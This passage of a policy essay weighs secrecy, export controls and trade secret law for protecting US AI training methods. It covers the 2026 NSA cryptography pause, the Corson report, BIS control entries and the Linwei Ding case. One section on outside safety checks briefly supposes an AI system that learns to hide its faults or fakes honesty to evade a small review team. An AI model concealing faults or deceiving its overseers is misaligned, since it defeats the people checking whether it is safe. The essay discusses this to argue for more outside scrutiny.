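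Fewer other barriers would reinforce an AI secrecy law. Competing private companies hold the methods, which have civilian as well as military uses. Advanced chips are scarce, but Chinese laboratories already have enough to start using a leaked method immediately. Supporters might answer that secrecy matters more when a rival already has the hardware, though such a rival may also discover the method independently.

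Mark and Scher accept that AI has much lower barriers to entry than nuclear weapons and that this makes secrecy harder to enforce. They also mention Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member who leaked Top Secret documents that circulated in online chat rooms in 2023. He had a clearance, and the legal penalties did not prevent the leak.

### The 2026 pause in cryptography research

In late 2026, the US government began to restrict one kind of private AI research without a new statute. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the companies told the government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause this work, and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal it.

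Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), according to two unnamed people quoted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The agency is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work of this kind and demand to see important findings first. It is unclear whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

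Cryptography is an easier case for secrecy than AI training methods. Experts can recognise an attack on a widely used code, and delaying its publication gives everyone time to switch to a safer code. Altman supports the government's role in this research but describes encryption as something of a special case. No similar fix would make a more efficient training method harmless to disclose.

Even here, some of the problems of born secrecy appeared quickly. One person quoted by Geo News said some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose access to it, the situation Quist described for nuclear research. The pause has also reportedly set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese laboratories kept working on the same problems, the pause could have used up around two thirds of that lead in this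 field.

The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects foreign companies to do the research that Americans cannot do. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) endorsed a similar warning from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But the companies restricted access to their findings and declined to publish their methods. They evidently think that keeping a particular result secret can allow time for repairs, even if stopping the research does not.

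The episode weakens the argument that the government needs a born-secret law to keep important AI research secret. Three leading companies reportedly stopped when the NSA asked them to, much as *Scientific American* and the centrifuge companies had complied with the Atomic Energy Commission. A statute would matter more if a company refused. It could also help researchers at the companies that agreed, because an informal request has no expiry date and no right of appeal.

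## The case for leaving AI research open

By 1982, the National Security Agency had a voluntary arrangement with cryptographers that let it review their papers and negotiate changes before publication. A panel of the US National Academies examined the arrangement that year and concluded that it was unlikely to suit other fields. The panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), sets out an argument for open research that opponents of AI controls still use. It is better known as the Corson report, after the panel's chairman, Dale Corson.

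### Security by accomplishment

The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored the study when officials feared that American research was helping the Soviet military. The panel agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring much American technology and that a significant part of it had damaged national security. But among the serious cases it examined, the panel saw no documented example that resulted directly from open scientific communication. The Soviets gained more from spying, legal purchases of equipment, companies that broke the law, and buyers in other countries who passed goods on.

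The panel described its opponents' strategy as security through secrecy. It preferred "security by accomplishment", which means discovering and applying things faster than a rival can. It accepted that some findings would reach the Soviets, but argued that the United States would stay ahead even if both sides read the same papers, because American industry and the American military could turn new science into products more quickly.

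The panel argued that openness speeds up research. When researchers publish, outside experts find their mistakes, other groups avoid repeating failed work, and people in distant fields sometimes find a use for the method. The panel's main economic example was the transistor. American researchers shared information about it freely in the early 1950s, and the panel credited this openness with the later US dominance in electronics and computers.

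The argument depends on how much secrecy would delay rivals and how much it would slow American research, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose open research makes American training methods three times as efficient each year, and a rival that copies everything runs six months behind. American methods are then about 1.7 times as efficient as the rival's. If secrecy lengthened the delay to ten months without slowing American research, that lead would grow to 2.5 times. If secrecy also slowed American progress from threefold to twofold a year, the lead would be only 1.8 times, and after two years American methods would be four times as efficient as at the start instead of nine.

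Secrecy works less well if the rival makes its own discoveries. If a rival improved threefold a year without copying while the United States improved only twofold, the United States would lose a third of its relative efficiency every year. Secrecy therefore looks best against a rival that copies, provided that it does little harm to research at home.

The panel also doubted that secrets would last. The United States had a monopoly on only a fraction of technology. The most important fact about a new technology was probably that it existed, because once one country had shown that something could work, others could invest in it with confidence. AI companies reveal that a better model is possible whenever they sell one, as OpenAI did with o1.

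### What the panel would have restricted

The panel did not want everything to be open. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has direct military applications, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
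- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The compute-saving method belongs to a company, so the test applies only by analogy. The method would probably meet the first condition, and it resembles a production technique closely enough to meet the second. The third is harder to meet, because more efficient training helps a military only indirectly. The method would no longer meet the fourth once a Chinese laboratory found a similar one.

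Even for research that met all four conditions but did not warrant classification, the National Academies panel preferred contract terms to export rules. It advised against applying the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to government-funded university work of this kind. A contract could instead exclude citizens of named countries from a project, or give the funding agency 60 days to request changes to a paper.

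The Corson panel was much more worried about know-how than about publication. In some projects, the panel wrote, the valuable result was a "recipe", a series of practical steps without which the scientific idea had little use. People learn such recipes by working beside a research team for a long time, and rarely from papers or short conversations, so the panel saw more danger in a foreign visitor who joined a project for months than in one who toured the laboratory. Knowledge of how to train AI models fits this description well. The Corson report therefore supports open publication of AI research, but it also gives advocates of control a respectable argument for protecting what laboratory staff know.

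### Directive 189

President Ronald Reagan adopted much of the panel's reasoning in September 1985. His National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires controlling federally funded fundamental research, the funding agency is to classify it, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. The directive omits the panel's intermediate category of unclassified research under special contract terms.

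This gives researchers a fairly clear rule that unclassified results are free to publish. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as a milestone, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that a careful reading of the directive and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole. The directive does allow restrictions provided for in "applicable U.S. Statutes", and Congress could add to those statutes.

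The directive is also limited to federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and expressly contrasts this with proprietary research. It therefore does not protect a company that pays for its own experiments and keeps the results secret.

The current US government still endorses open research in general terms. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) describes American research as open and more secure than before, and promises to reduce unnecessary classification. It also calls for automated vetting of grant proposals, continuous monitoring of some projects, and a ban on funding fundamental research at companies on a US list of Chinese military companies.

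Universities are more concerned about how agencies apply such policies. In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to investigate their ties with China, Russia and Iran or risk losing federal money, according to AIP's *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026). The National Science Foundation has proposed limits on international partnerships, and *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that research organisations expect even a softened version to discourage useful collaborations. These measures mainly affect who receives money and who takes part in a project, so an agency can make them much stricter without formally restricting what researchers publish.

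### Which part of AI to control

*Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, is the best-known application of this thinking to AI. It compares the points at which a government could intervene.

| Control point | Flynn's advice in 2020 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
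| General-purpose software, untrained algorithms and non-military datasets | No new controls | Most of the software is public, and controls would hurt US companies and research |
| Software for one application, trained algorithms and militarily sensitive data | Control by use and user, under existing rules | Developers already want to prevent copying |
| AI chips | No broad controls until equipment controls are in place | China would respond by building its own chip industry |
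| Chipmaking equipment | Strict controls, as a high priority | A few firms in allied democracies make it, and it is hard to copy or smuggle |

Flynn compared general-purpose AI software to a machine shop, where engineers make specialised tools. American companies had built many of the most popular software packages of this kind and given them away, because outside programmers improve the software for free, new employees arrive already knowing it, and the companies can sell related products. An export control would therefore require companies to guard software that they wanted everyone to use. It would also make it harder for Americans to share the software with one another, since they mostly do so online.

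Chipmaking equipment had the opposite properties. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together held 94 percent of the market. A single company made the photolithography machines that Flynn singled out, producing a few dozen a year at $116 million each. Officials can count and track such machines.

The advice on chips came from an earlier failure of US controls. When they stopped Intel from supplying processors for the TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer, its builders used Chinese processors instead. The machine became the fastest in the world within a year and a half, and the Chinese processor industry gained income and experience that Intel lost. The United States did not follow Flynn's advice to wait. It added to its 2022 chip rules in October 2023 and April 2024, according to Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024).

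Parts of the analysis are also out of date. Flynn assumed that a trained system could do only one narrow task, so the law could treat it like a specialised tool. A single model can now write software, answer medical questions and look for security flaws, which makes it much harder to control AI by application. The distinction between scarce machines and widely available methods is less dated.

The Chinese company Tencent trained its 2024 model Hunyuan-Large partly with tools that American companies had already made public. It used Nvidia H20 chips, which US rules then allowed it to buy. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examined the model's code and found a number format that Google had introduced in 2019 and a Microsoft software library that splits a model across many chips. The number format is part of a technique that can make training up to 2.5 times as fast, nearly as large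 a gain as the tripling in the earlier example. Tencent also published its own training code and the model's weights, which Americans could study.

The case supports Flynn's claim that export rules could do little about general methods. But it complicates the other half of Flynn's recommendation, equipment controls, because the same public methods help a rival manage with fewer or weaker chips. Gupta and colleagues conclude that more efficient training has eroded the advantage that hardware controls gave the United States. A defender of openness can still prefer equipment controls, but has to accept that open research makes them less effective.

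### Universities and foreign researchers

Flynn also expected controls to drive researchers away. Many leading AI researchers in the United States come from abroad, and Americans often want to work with them. If the law restricted what colleagues could discuss, some foreign researchers would go elsewhere, and the countries that received them would benefit.

In May 2024 a House committee voted 43 to 3 to approve the ENFORCE Act, a bill to let the government require licences for exports of certain AI systems. Its interim definition of these systems included any that someone "could foreseeably" modify to perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk. Brookings thought this might cover most advanced AI, including image recognition, which helps doctors read scans and armies identify targets.

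Under the deemed-export rule, a university would need licences before many of its foreign graduate students could work with controlled AI technology. Foreign students make up the majority of graduate students in computing. The university could scale back the research or set up separate projects for students with the right citizenship. Brookings considered separate projects impractical for most universities, and also undesirable because many foreign students stay and start American companies.

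Brookings acknowledged that BIS would not necessarily adopt the broadest reading. The exclusions for published and fundamental research would also protect much university work from a control on techniques. The danger is greatest when academics work with a company's secrets. If the company with the compute-saving method asked a university group to test it, and BIS had restricted its export to China, a Chinese doctoral student might have to leave the project.

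US policy on foreign researchers is inconsistent. The August 2026 strategy calls for attracting "top-tier global talent". Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) contrasts this with the previous year's National Security Strategy, which described global talent as undercutting American workers. The administration has also pursued a $100,000 fee for skilled-worker visas and has limited student visas to four years. Controls on AI techniques would add to these deterrents, though their effect would be hard to separate from that of the visa rules.

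China's own research strengthens the older argument in one respect. In 1982 the panel could assume that knowledge flowed mainly out of the United States. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* reports that China now contributes to almost 30 percent of the world's scientific papers, nearly twice the American share. Papers with authors from both countries fell from about 55,000 in 2017 to 45,000 in 2022, and joint work on advanced neural network applications fell by more than half over a decade. The institute argues that Americans are losing early knowledge of Chinese work while China keeps learning from American publications.

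The number of papers is weak evidence of who has the best methods for training large models, and Americans can read a published Chinese paper without a Chinese co-author. But the figures make it harder to treat China simply as an imitator. The institute favours some limits on collaboration. Its later *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* sorts projects into green, yellow and red categories, where red means the risks are serious enough to rule a project out.

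### Outside checks on safety

A newer argument for openness is that secrecy makes unsafe models harder to detect. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo considers a company that secretly builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Perhaps a few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy. They would be in a hurry and hesitant to consult outsiders who might leak. If the system had learned to hide its faults, a group that small could easily miss them.

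Kokotajlo used to think openness would make the race between developers worse, but came to believe that they would race as hard as they could anyway. He also expects China's government to learn about a secret American project through spying, even if the project stays hidden from the American public. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

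He proposes that companies publish what their systems can do and why they consider them safe. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to models in internal use, while keeping the weights protected. He estimates that these steps would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models.

The safety argument is for openness about abilities and risks, and much of it is compatible with keeping training methods secret. An outside researcher could test a model for dangerous behaviour without knowing how the company had saved a third of its computation. Other methods matter more to safety. If a company rewards a model for appearing honest, a researcher who knows how the reward works has a better idea of where to look for deception. Classification would shut out far more outside researchers than an export control aimed at China, so the safety argument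 is much stronger against classification.

### The secrets companies already keep

Leading AI companies already withhold some of their most valuable methods, which weakens the case for openness. When OpenAI declined to release a trained model called GPT-2 in 2019, many researchers objected, even though it had published the software and much of the data. Five years later it sold access to o1 without publishing the training method. Flynn observes that companies want their software to spread, which is true of general libraries but not of the method behind o1. Directive 189 does not support the case for openness here either, because it excludes proprietary research. Advocates of control can fairly say that a narrow rule on unpublished methods would prevent few scientific papers, since the companies were not going to publish those methods anyway.

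Defenders of openness respond that secret methods depend on a much larger body of public work, as Tencent's model did, and that a badly drafted rule would restrict that work too. They add that Brookings's concern about universities becomes more pressing as companies publish less, because universities then account for more of the research that remains open. In Kokotajlo's view, secrecy at the companies is itself a danger, so the government should not reinforce it.

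These answers are persuasive against a broad control but weaker against a rule that covers one unpublished method at one company, which would mainly burden the staff. A company can keep a method from its competitors and still let a Chinese engineer work on it. But the Corson panel expected know-how to leak through long, close involvement in a project, so defenders of openness have to argue that the engineer's contribution is worth the risk.

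*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) suggests a compromise in which laboratories continue to recruit from abroad but vet people according to the risk they pose. A Chinese engineer who passed could keep working on the compute-saving method, but the work would require a licence if BIS had listed the method for China.

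## The case for relying on trade secret law and company security

The company with the compute-saving method already restricts access to it. Staff sign confidentiality agreements, few of them can open the memo, and the company can sue a former employee who gives the method to a competitor. Some people think this is roughly the right arrangement. Owners would decide which methods to keep secret and how to guard them. The government would prosecute thieves and help with security, but it would not require a license to explain a training method.

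A company knows which of its methods its competitors lack, and it can start protecting a new method the day it discovers it. Trade secret law also applies when an American takes the method to an American rival, while export controls normally do not.

### What counts as a trade secret

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made it a federal crime to steal trade secrets, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let owners sue in federal court. Both use the definition in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which covers almost any business, scientific or technical information, written down or not. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

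The legal definition of a trade secret does not list the measures an owner must take to protect it. Courts usually look for ordinary precautions such as confidentiality agreements, passwords and limits on who can open a file. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has a model jury instruction titled *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*. Its commentary explains that prosecutors must prove the owner took reasonable measures, but need not prove that the secret never got out. A company can therefore have imperfect security and still win its case.

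The compute-saving method would probably qualify even if it were a clever combination of published techniques. Under the Ninth Circuit instruction, a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret even if every part is generally known. This matters in AI because much of a training recipe consists of choices among published methods.

It is harder to say whether training know-how counts as a trade secret. According to the same instruction, facts that an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, but the personal skills, talents and abilities that the employee develops at work cannot. An engineer who remembers the exact settings of a training run may be taking a trade secret to the next job, whereas being good at noticing when a run is going wrong is a skill. Much knowledge lies between these, such as a general sense of which lines of research are not worth trying.

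The statute also expressly permits independent derivation and reverse engineering. A rival that finds the method through its own experiments can use, sell or publish it. A customer who works out the method from the model's answers may be free to do the same. But the U.S. Code counts misrepresentation as an improper means of getting a secret, so a rival that opened accounts under false names would be in a weaker position.

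### What owners and prosecutors must prove

In a civil case, the company must show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used its trade secret, and knew or had reason to know that the secret came from theft, deception or a breach of confidence. The court can then order the defendant to stop and award the company its losses, plus any further profit the defendant made. If the conduct was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount, so an award of $50 million could become $150 million. The company has three years to sue from when it discovered, or should have discovered, the misappropriation.

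A court cannot forbid someone to take a job. It can put conditions on the job, but these must be based on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, "not merely on the information the person knows". A court therefore cannot keep an engineer from joining a competitor just because the engineer knows a compute-saving method.

The criminal offence of trade secret theft, under 18 U.S.C. § 1832, has a stricter mental element. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took or copied the secret, intended someone other than the owner to profit from it, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner.

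Prosecutors can prove economic espionage without showing harm to the owner. The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)* requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the act would benefit a foreign government, its agent, or an organisation that a foreign government substantially controls. The Second Circuit held in 2024 that the foreign government need not have taken part, because the offence depends on the defendant's intent. The maximum sentence is 15 years per count, compared with 10 for trade secret theft.

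### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, as a software engineer in 2019. Starting in spring 2022, he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the government's total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, over roughly a year.

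The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). They covered the infrastructure for training models more than the training methods. While still at Google, Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China. He told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*.

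Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of theft. In February 2025 they expanded the case to cover seven categories of secret, with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

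The espionage counts failed largely because of timing. Prosecutors told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from autumn 2023. Even then, Judge Chhabria found only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

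On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and spend two years under supervision after release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*), and Ding is appealing the theft convictions (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

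Supporters of this approach can point out that prosecutors won seven convictions in the Ding case without a control list, a licence or a new statute. The result is less impressive as a deterrent. By comparison, the U.S. Department of Justice obtained a 46-month sentence for Chenguang Gong, an engineer who admitted a single count of stealing missile-detection technology. The Ding case took about two and a half years from arrest to sentence, a period that spans several generations of AI models. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that Google detected and reported the copying, but that the material is still gone.

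The government has since acted against Ding's financial backers. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, a startup programme that had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake, along with three linked entities. Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) reproduces the terms for one MiraclePlus fund. They freeze the fund's US property, ban almost all transactions with it and stop American banks from lending to it.

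The sanctions rest on a 2022 law that the government first used in February 2026. Foley's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft* explains that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the people who benefit from a theft are overseas. Sanctions can affect an investor outside the jurisdiction of American courts, but they matter much less to a firm with no American money or customers.

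### When one laboratory sues another

In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in a federal court in California, alleging that OpenAI had hired away its employees to get secrets, including source code and methods for building data centres quickly. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI encouraged the employees to take anything, or that the employees used stolen secrets once they worked there.

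A company must therefore show more than that its rival hired someone who had taken files. This requirement protects ordinary hiring, but it makes misuse hard to prove, because outsiders cannot see a competitor's training code. A court can order a defendant to hand over evidence, but the company usually needs some evidence of its own first.

### Vetting staff by risk

Lawsuits and prosecutions come after a leak, so this approach also depends on companies choosing carefully whom they trust. In July 2026, Khawam and Schnabel proposed risk-based vetting as an alternative to excluding foreigners.

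Recent cases give some support to the idea that nationality is a poor guide. Gong was a citizen of both the United States and China, so the deemed-export rules would have treated him as an American. In October 2026 a court kept in custody a former OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that prosecutors stressed the engineer's ties to Saudi Arabia, so a ban on Chinese staff would have missed that case too.

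A rule excluding Chinese nationals would have stopped Ding, along with every other Chinese engineer at Google. The signs that set him apart were an offer to become chief technology officer of a Chinese company, a business he ran on the side, an application to a Chinese government talent programme and a year of uploading Google's files. All of these came after Google hired him in 2019, so a background check at that time would not have found them. Vetting has to continue after hiring, and a laboratory might reasonably concentrate it on the few dozen people who know its most valuable methods.

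Risk-based vetting can also amount to a nationality bar, for example if a company counts relatives in China as a serious risk. Companies know less than intelligence agencies about who is recruiting their staff, so they would need the government's help. The White House has already promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about Chinese efforts to copy their models, according to The Next Web. The government can also screen visa applicants, which Fischer and colleagues thought in 2021 might prevent some espionage but would make it harder for American companies and universities to recruit.

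### The three systems compared

The table is written as if BIS had listed the compute-saving method for China and Congress had passed a born-secret law covering it, though neither has happened.

| | Trade secret law | Export control | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The owner, then a court if there is a dispute | BIS | Congress defines the subject and an agency applies the definition |
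| What is covered | Valuable information that the owner has reasonably protected | Listed technology, and transfers that BIS names in a letter | Everything in the secret category, whoever owns it |
| Independent discoverers | Free to use, sell and publish | In the US, need a licence to share it privately with restricted foreigners | Bound if they are under US jurisdiction |
| Effect of publication | Ends the secret, but whoever leaked it is still liable | Takes the information outside the rules | Does not automatically end secrecy |
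| Longest prison term per offence | 10 years for theft, 15 for economic espionage | 20 years | Life, if the law copies the Atomic Energy Act |
| Speed | Protection is immediate, but a prosecution can take years | A letter is quick, but a new rule can take months | Secrecy is automatic, but clearances are slow |
| Main cost | Security and legal fees, which the owner pays | Licences, lost sales and limits on hiring | Clearances, excluded staff and slower research |

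Suppose an engineer who worked on the method joins a US rival. Under trade secret law, the engineer can start work immediately but may not hand over the memo or explain the method. If the engineer does either and the rival knowingly uses the information, the company can sue both. Export control would permit the explanation unless a listener was a Chinese citizen without a green card. Under classification, the engineer could discuss the method only with cleared colleagues. If the rival had already found the method independently, it could keep using it under trade secret law, but the born-secret law would cover its version too.

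If the engineer instead joins a private firm in China, the disclosure still breaches trade secret law, but American courts may have no practical way to stop the firm from using the method. Criminal trade secret law covers conduct abroad only if the offender is a US citizen, a permanent resident or an American organisation, or if someone acted in the United States to further the offence. An engineer who copied the memo in California before leaving would meet that last condition, but a Chinese citizen on a work visa who learned the method legitimately, remembered it and decided to reveal it only after moving to Shanghai may not. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors would also have to link the engineer's intentions to the Chinese state.

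An export control would fill part of this gap. The engineer would need a licence to explain the method in China, and prosecutors would not have to prove who owned the secret or that the owner had guarded it. They would still have to find out about the conversation and arrest the engineer. Classification would probably have kept a Chinese citizen from learning the method, but the company would have lost that engineer's work on it.

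### Do companies protect their secrets enough?

The main objection is that a company will spend too little on security because it bears only part of the loss from a theft. In a hypothetical example, the theft of an algorithmic method would cost the company $200 million and the rest of the country another $1 billion. Better security would cost the company $40 million a year and cut the annual risk of theft from 20 percent to 10 percent. This would reduce the country's losses by an average of $120 million a year, but only $20 million of that would be the company's, so the company would not pay for the improvement.

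Trade secret law does not correct this. "Reasonable measures" are precautions that satisfy a court in a dispute between an owner and an alleged thief, and they may be far too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service. Ding uploaded material from Google for a year, even though Google has far more money for security than most AI companies, which suggests the worry is realistic.

Supporters can reply that this is an argument for better security, not for licensing knowledge. If the government paid $25 million of the annual cost in the example, the company would gain by paying the other $15 million. The government could also make strong security a condition of its AI contracts. An export licence requirement would not have made Google's systems harder to copy from.

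The reply works less well when the owner wants to sell. If a Chinese laboratory offered the company $300 million for the method, the company would gain $100 million and the country would still lose $1 billion. Trade secret law would allow the sale because the owner consented. A leading laboratory may not want to strengthen a competitor at any price, but the data firms in Dagher's proposal are in the business of selling expertise. Someone who otherwise prefers trade secret law could accept an export control on such sales without extending it to conversations between colleagues.

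## Can a rule define the techniques it controls?

An export control on AI training methods has to describe them clearly enough for a company to follow the rule and a court to enforce it. BIS has approached this problem in three ways since 2018. It began with whole fields of research, then described a single software tool, and finally controlled trained models instead of methods.

### The 2018 list of fields

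The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, but lets officials decide which technologies those are. Under section 1758, several agencies identify them together, using both public and classified information. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread abroad.

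Once the agencies have identified a technology, BIS must require a licence at least for countries under a US embargo, including those, like China, under only an arms embargo. If the agencies identified the compute-saving method, the company would need a licence to explain it to a Chinese laboratory, or to a Chinese colleague in San Francisco who has no green card.

In November 2018 BIS asked the public to help it find such technologies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) covered 14 categories, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. The AI category contained 11 entries:

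- neural networks and deep learning
- evolutionary and genetic computation
- reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards
- computer vision
- expert systems, such as decision-support software
- speech and audio processing
- natural language processing, such as machine translation
- planning, such as scheduling and game playing
- audio and video manipulation, such as voice cloning and deepfakes
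- AI cloud technologies
- AI chipsets

The notice itself imposed no controls. BIS described the entries as fields in which it would look for specific technologies, and it did not propose to extend its rules to fundamental research. It gave the public 30 days to comment on seven topics, the first of which was how to define emerging technology.

The list would have been far too broad to serve as a definition. A control on planning would have covered chess programs and airline crew scheduling software. A control on deep learning would have covered the compute-saving method along with nearly every other unpublished idea in the field. Flynn's later objections to controls on general-purpose AI software apply to most of the list's entries.

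The three statutory criteria don't narrow the list much, because they help officials decide whether a control is worthwhile only after a specific technology has been identified. Foreign development of training methods is also hard to judge, because a Chinese laboratory that had found the compute-saving method would have as much reason to hide it as the American company has.

### One tool with four features

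On 6 January 2020 BIS tried a much narrower description. It created ECCN 0D521 for software that trains a neural network to analyse geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs, and "point clouds", which are sets of measured points in space. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) reproduces the entry, which applied only to a program with all four of these features:

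1. A graphical interface lets the user mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, to give the program examples of what to look for and what to ignore.
2. The program evens out differences of scale, colour and rotation among the examples of the object.
3. It trains a deep convolutional neural network, a type often used for images, to detect the object from both sets of examples.
4. It uses the trained network to find objects in the imagery by matching their rotational pattern with that of the examples.

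An engineer could check a program against this list quickly and with little doubt. But because the list was so specific, the control was easy to avoid. A developer could replace the graphical interface with typed commands, or skip the colour adjustment, and the program would no longer have all four features, though it might still find vehicles for an army almost as well.

The entry was also temporary. BIS uses the 0Y521 series for items it thinks should be controlled but that fit no existing entry. An item stays there for one year, and BIS can extend this by a year, up to twice, if the United States has proposed the control to the relevant international group. For this software, that was the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose member states set common control lists by consensus. The United States submitted its proposal within the first year. The group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the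 pandemic, and its limited meetings in 2021 left too little time to discuss the proposal.

BIS extended the entry in January 2021 and for the final time in January 2022, until 6 January 2023. The software would then become EAR99 unless BIS gave it another entry or a senior official found that national security or foreign policy justified keeping it on the temporary list. Pandemics are unusual, but a year is a long time in AI even without disruption to meetings.

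BIS had an easier time defining physical items and chip design technology. *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies* describes section 1758 controls on two semiconductor materials, software for designing chips with one type of transistor, and a combustion technology for gas turbines. *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* describes later controls on quantum computers, chipmaking tools and the 3D printing of metal parts. BIS also proposed controls on four marine toxins. None of these is a method for training AI. A laboratory can identify a toxin by its chemistry, but two engineers may disagree about whether they are using the same training method.

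BIS gave up sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational", the two terms its statute uses. *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* reports that the agency expected the change to speed up its work.

### Why weights were easier to define

The January 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion added a new entry, ECCN 4E091, which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations.

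This wording has practical advantages over a description of a method. Weights are a file, so a company can find out which computers hold them. The developer of an advanced model decides how many operations to use before training starts, so it already knows whether the model will exceed the threshold. It is also usually easy to tell whether the weights are public. A training method has no comparable unit, and part of it may exist only in an engineer's memory.

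Even so, BIS needed several extra rules to apply the count. The count included fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, but excluded the collection and preparation of data. Someone who fine-tuned a published model stayed outside the control if the extra training stayed within a limit of 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

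The Bureau of Industry and Security also tried to keep the entry up to date. It exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on widely used tests. As published models improved, the threshold could rise without a new rule.

The number of training operations is only a proxy for what a model can do, as BIS acknowledged. It observed that more computation tends to give better performance "given a fixed model architecture", but developers keep changing their methods. If a company needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model, the compute-saving method could let it train an equally good one with 0.8 × 10²⁶, and the weights would fall below the threshold. The entry would therefore cover less of the company's work as its methods improved.

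BIS attributed the lead of closed models over open ones partly to "proprietary algorithmic advances". But it reasoned that a foreign adversary with a model's architecture and code would still need either the weights or thousands of advanced chips to train new ones. This is a good reason to start with weights and chips, though it is little reassurance against a rival that already has the chips.

The entry also restricted hiring less than a control on methods probably would. BIS exempted deemed exports to employees of companies headquartered in the United States or 18 other places, mostly close allies. A Chinese engineer at an American laboratory could therefore have worked with the weights without a licence. A control on methods could include the same exemption, but it would then do nothing about the know-how such an engineer might take to the next job.

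### The end of the weights entry

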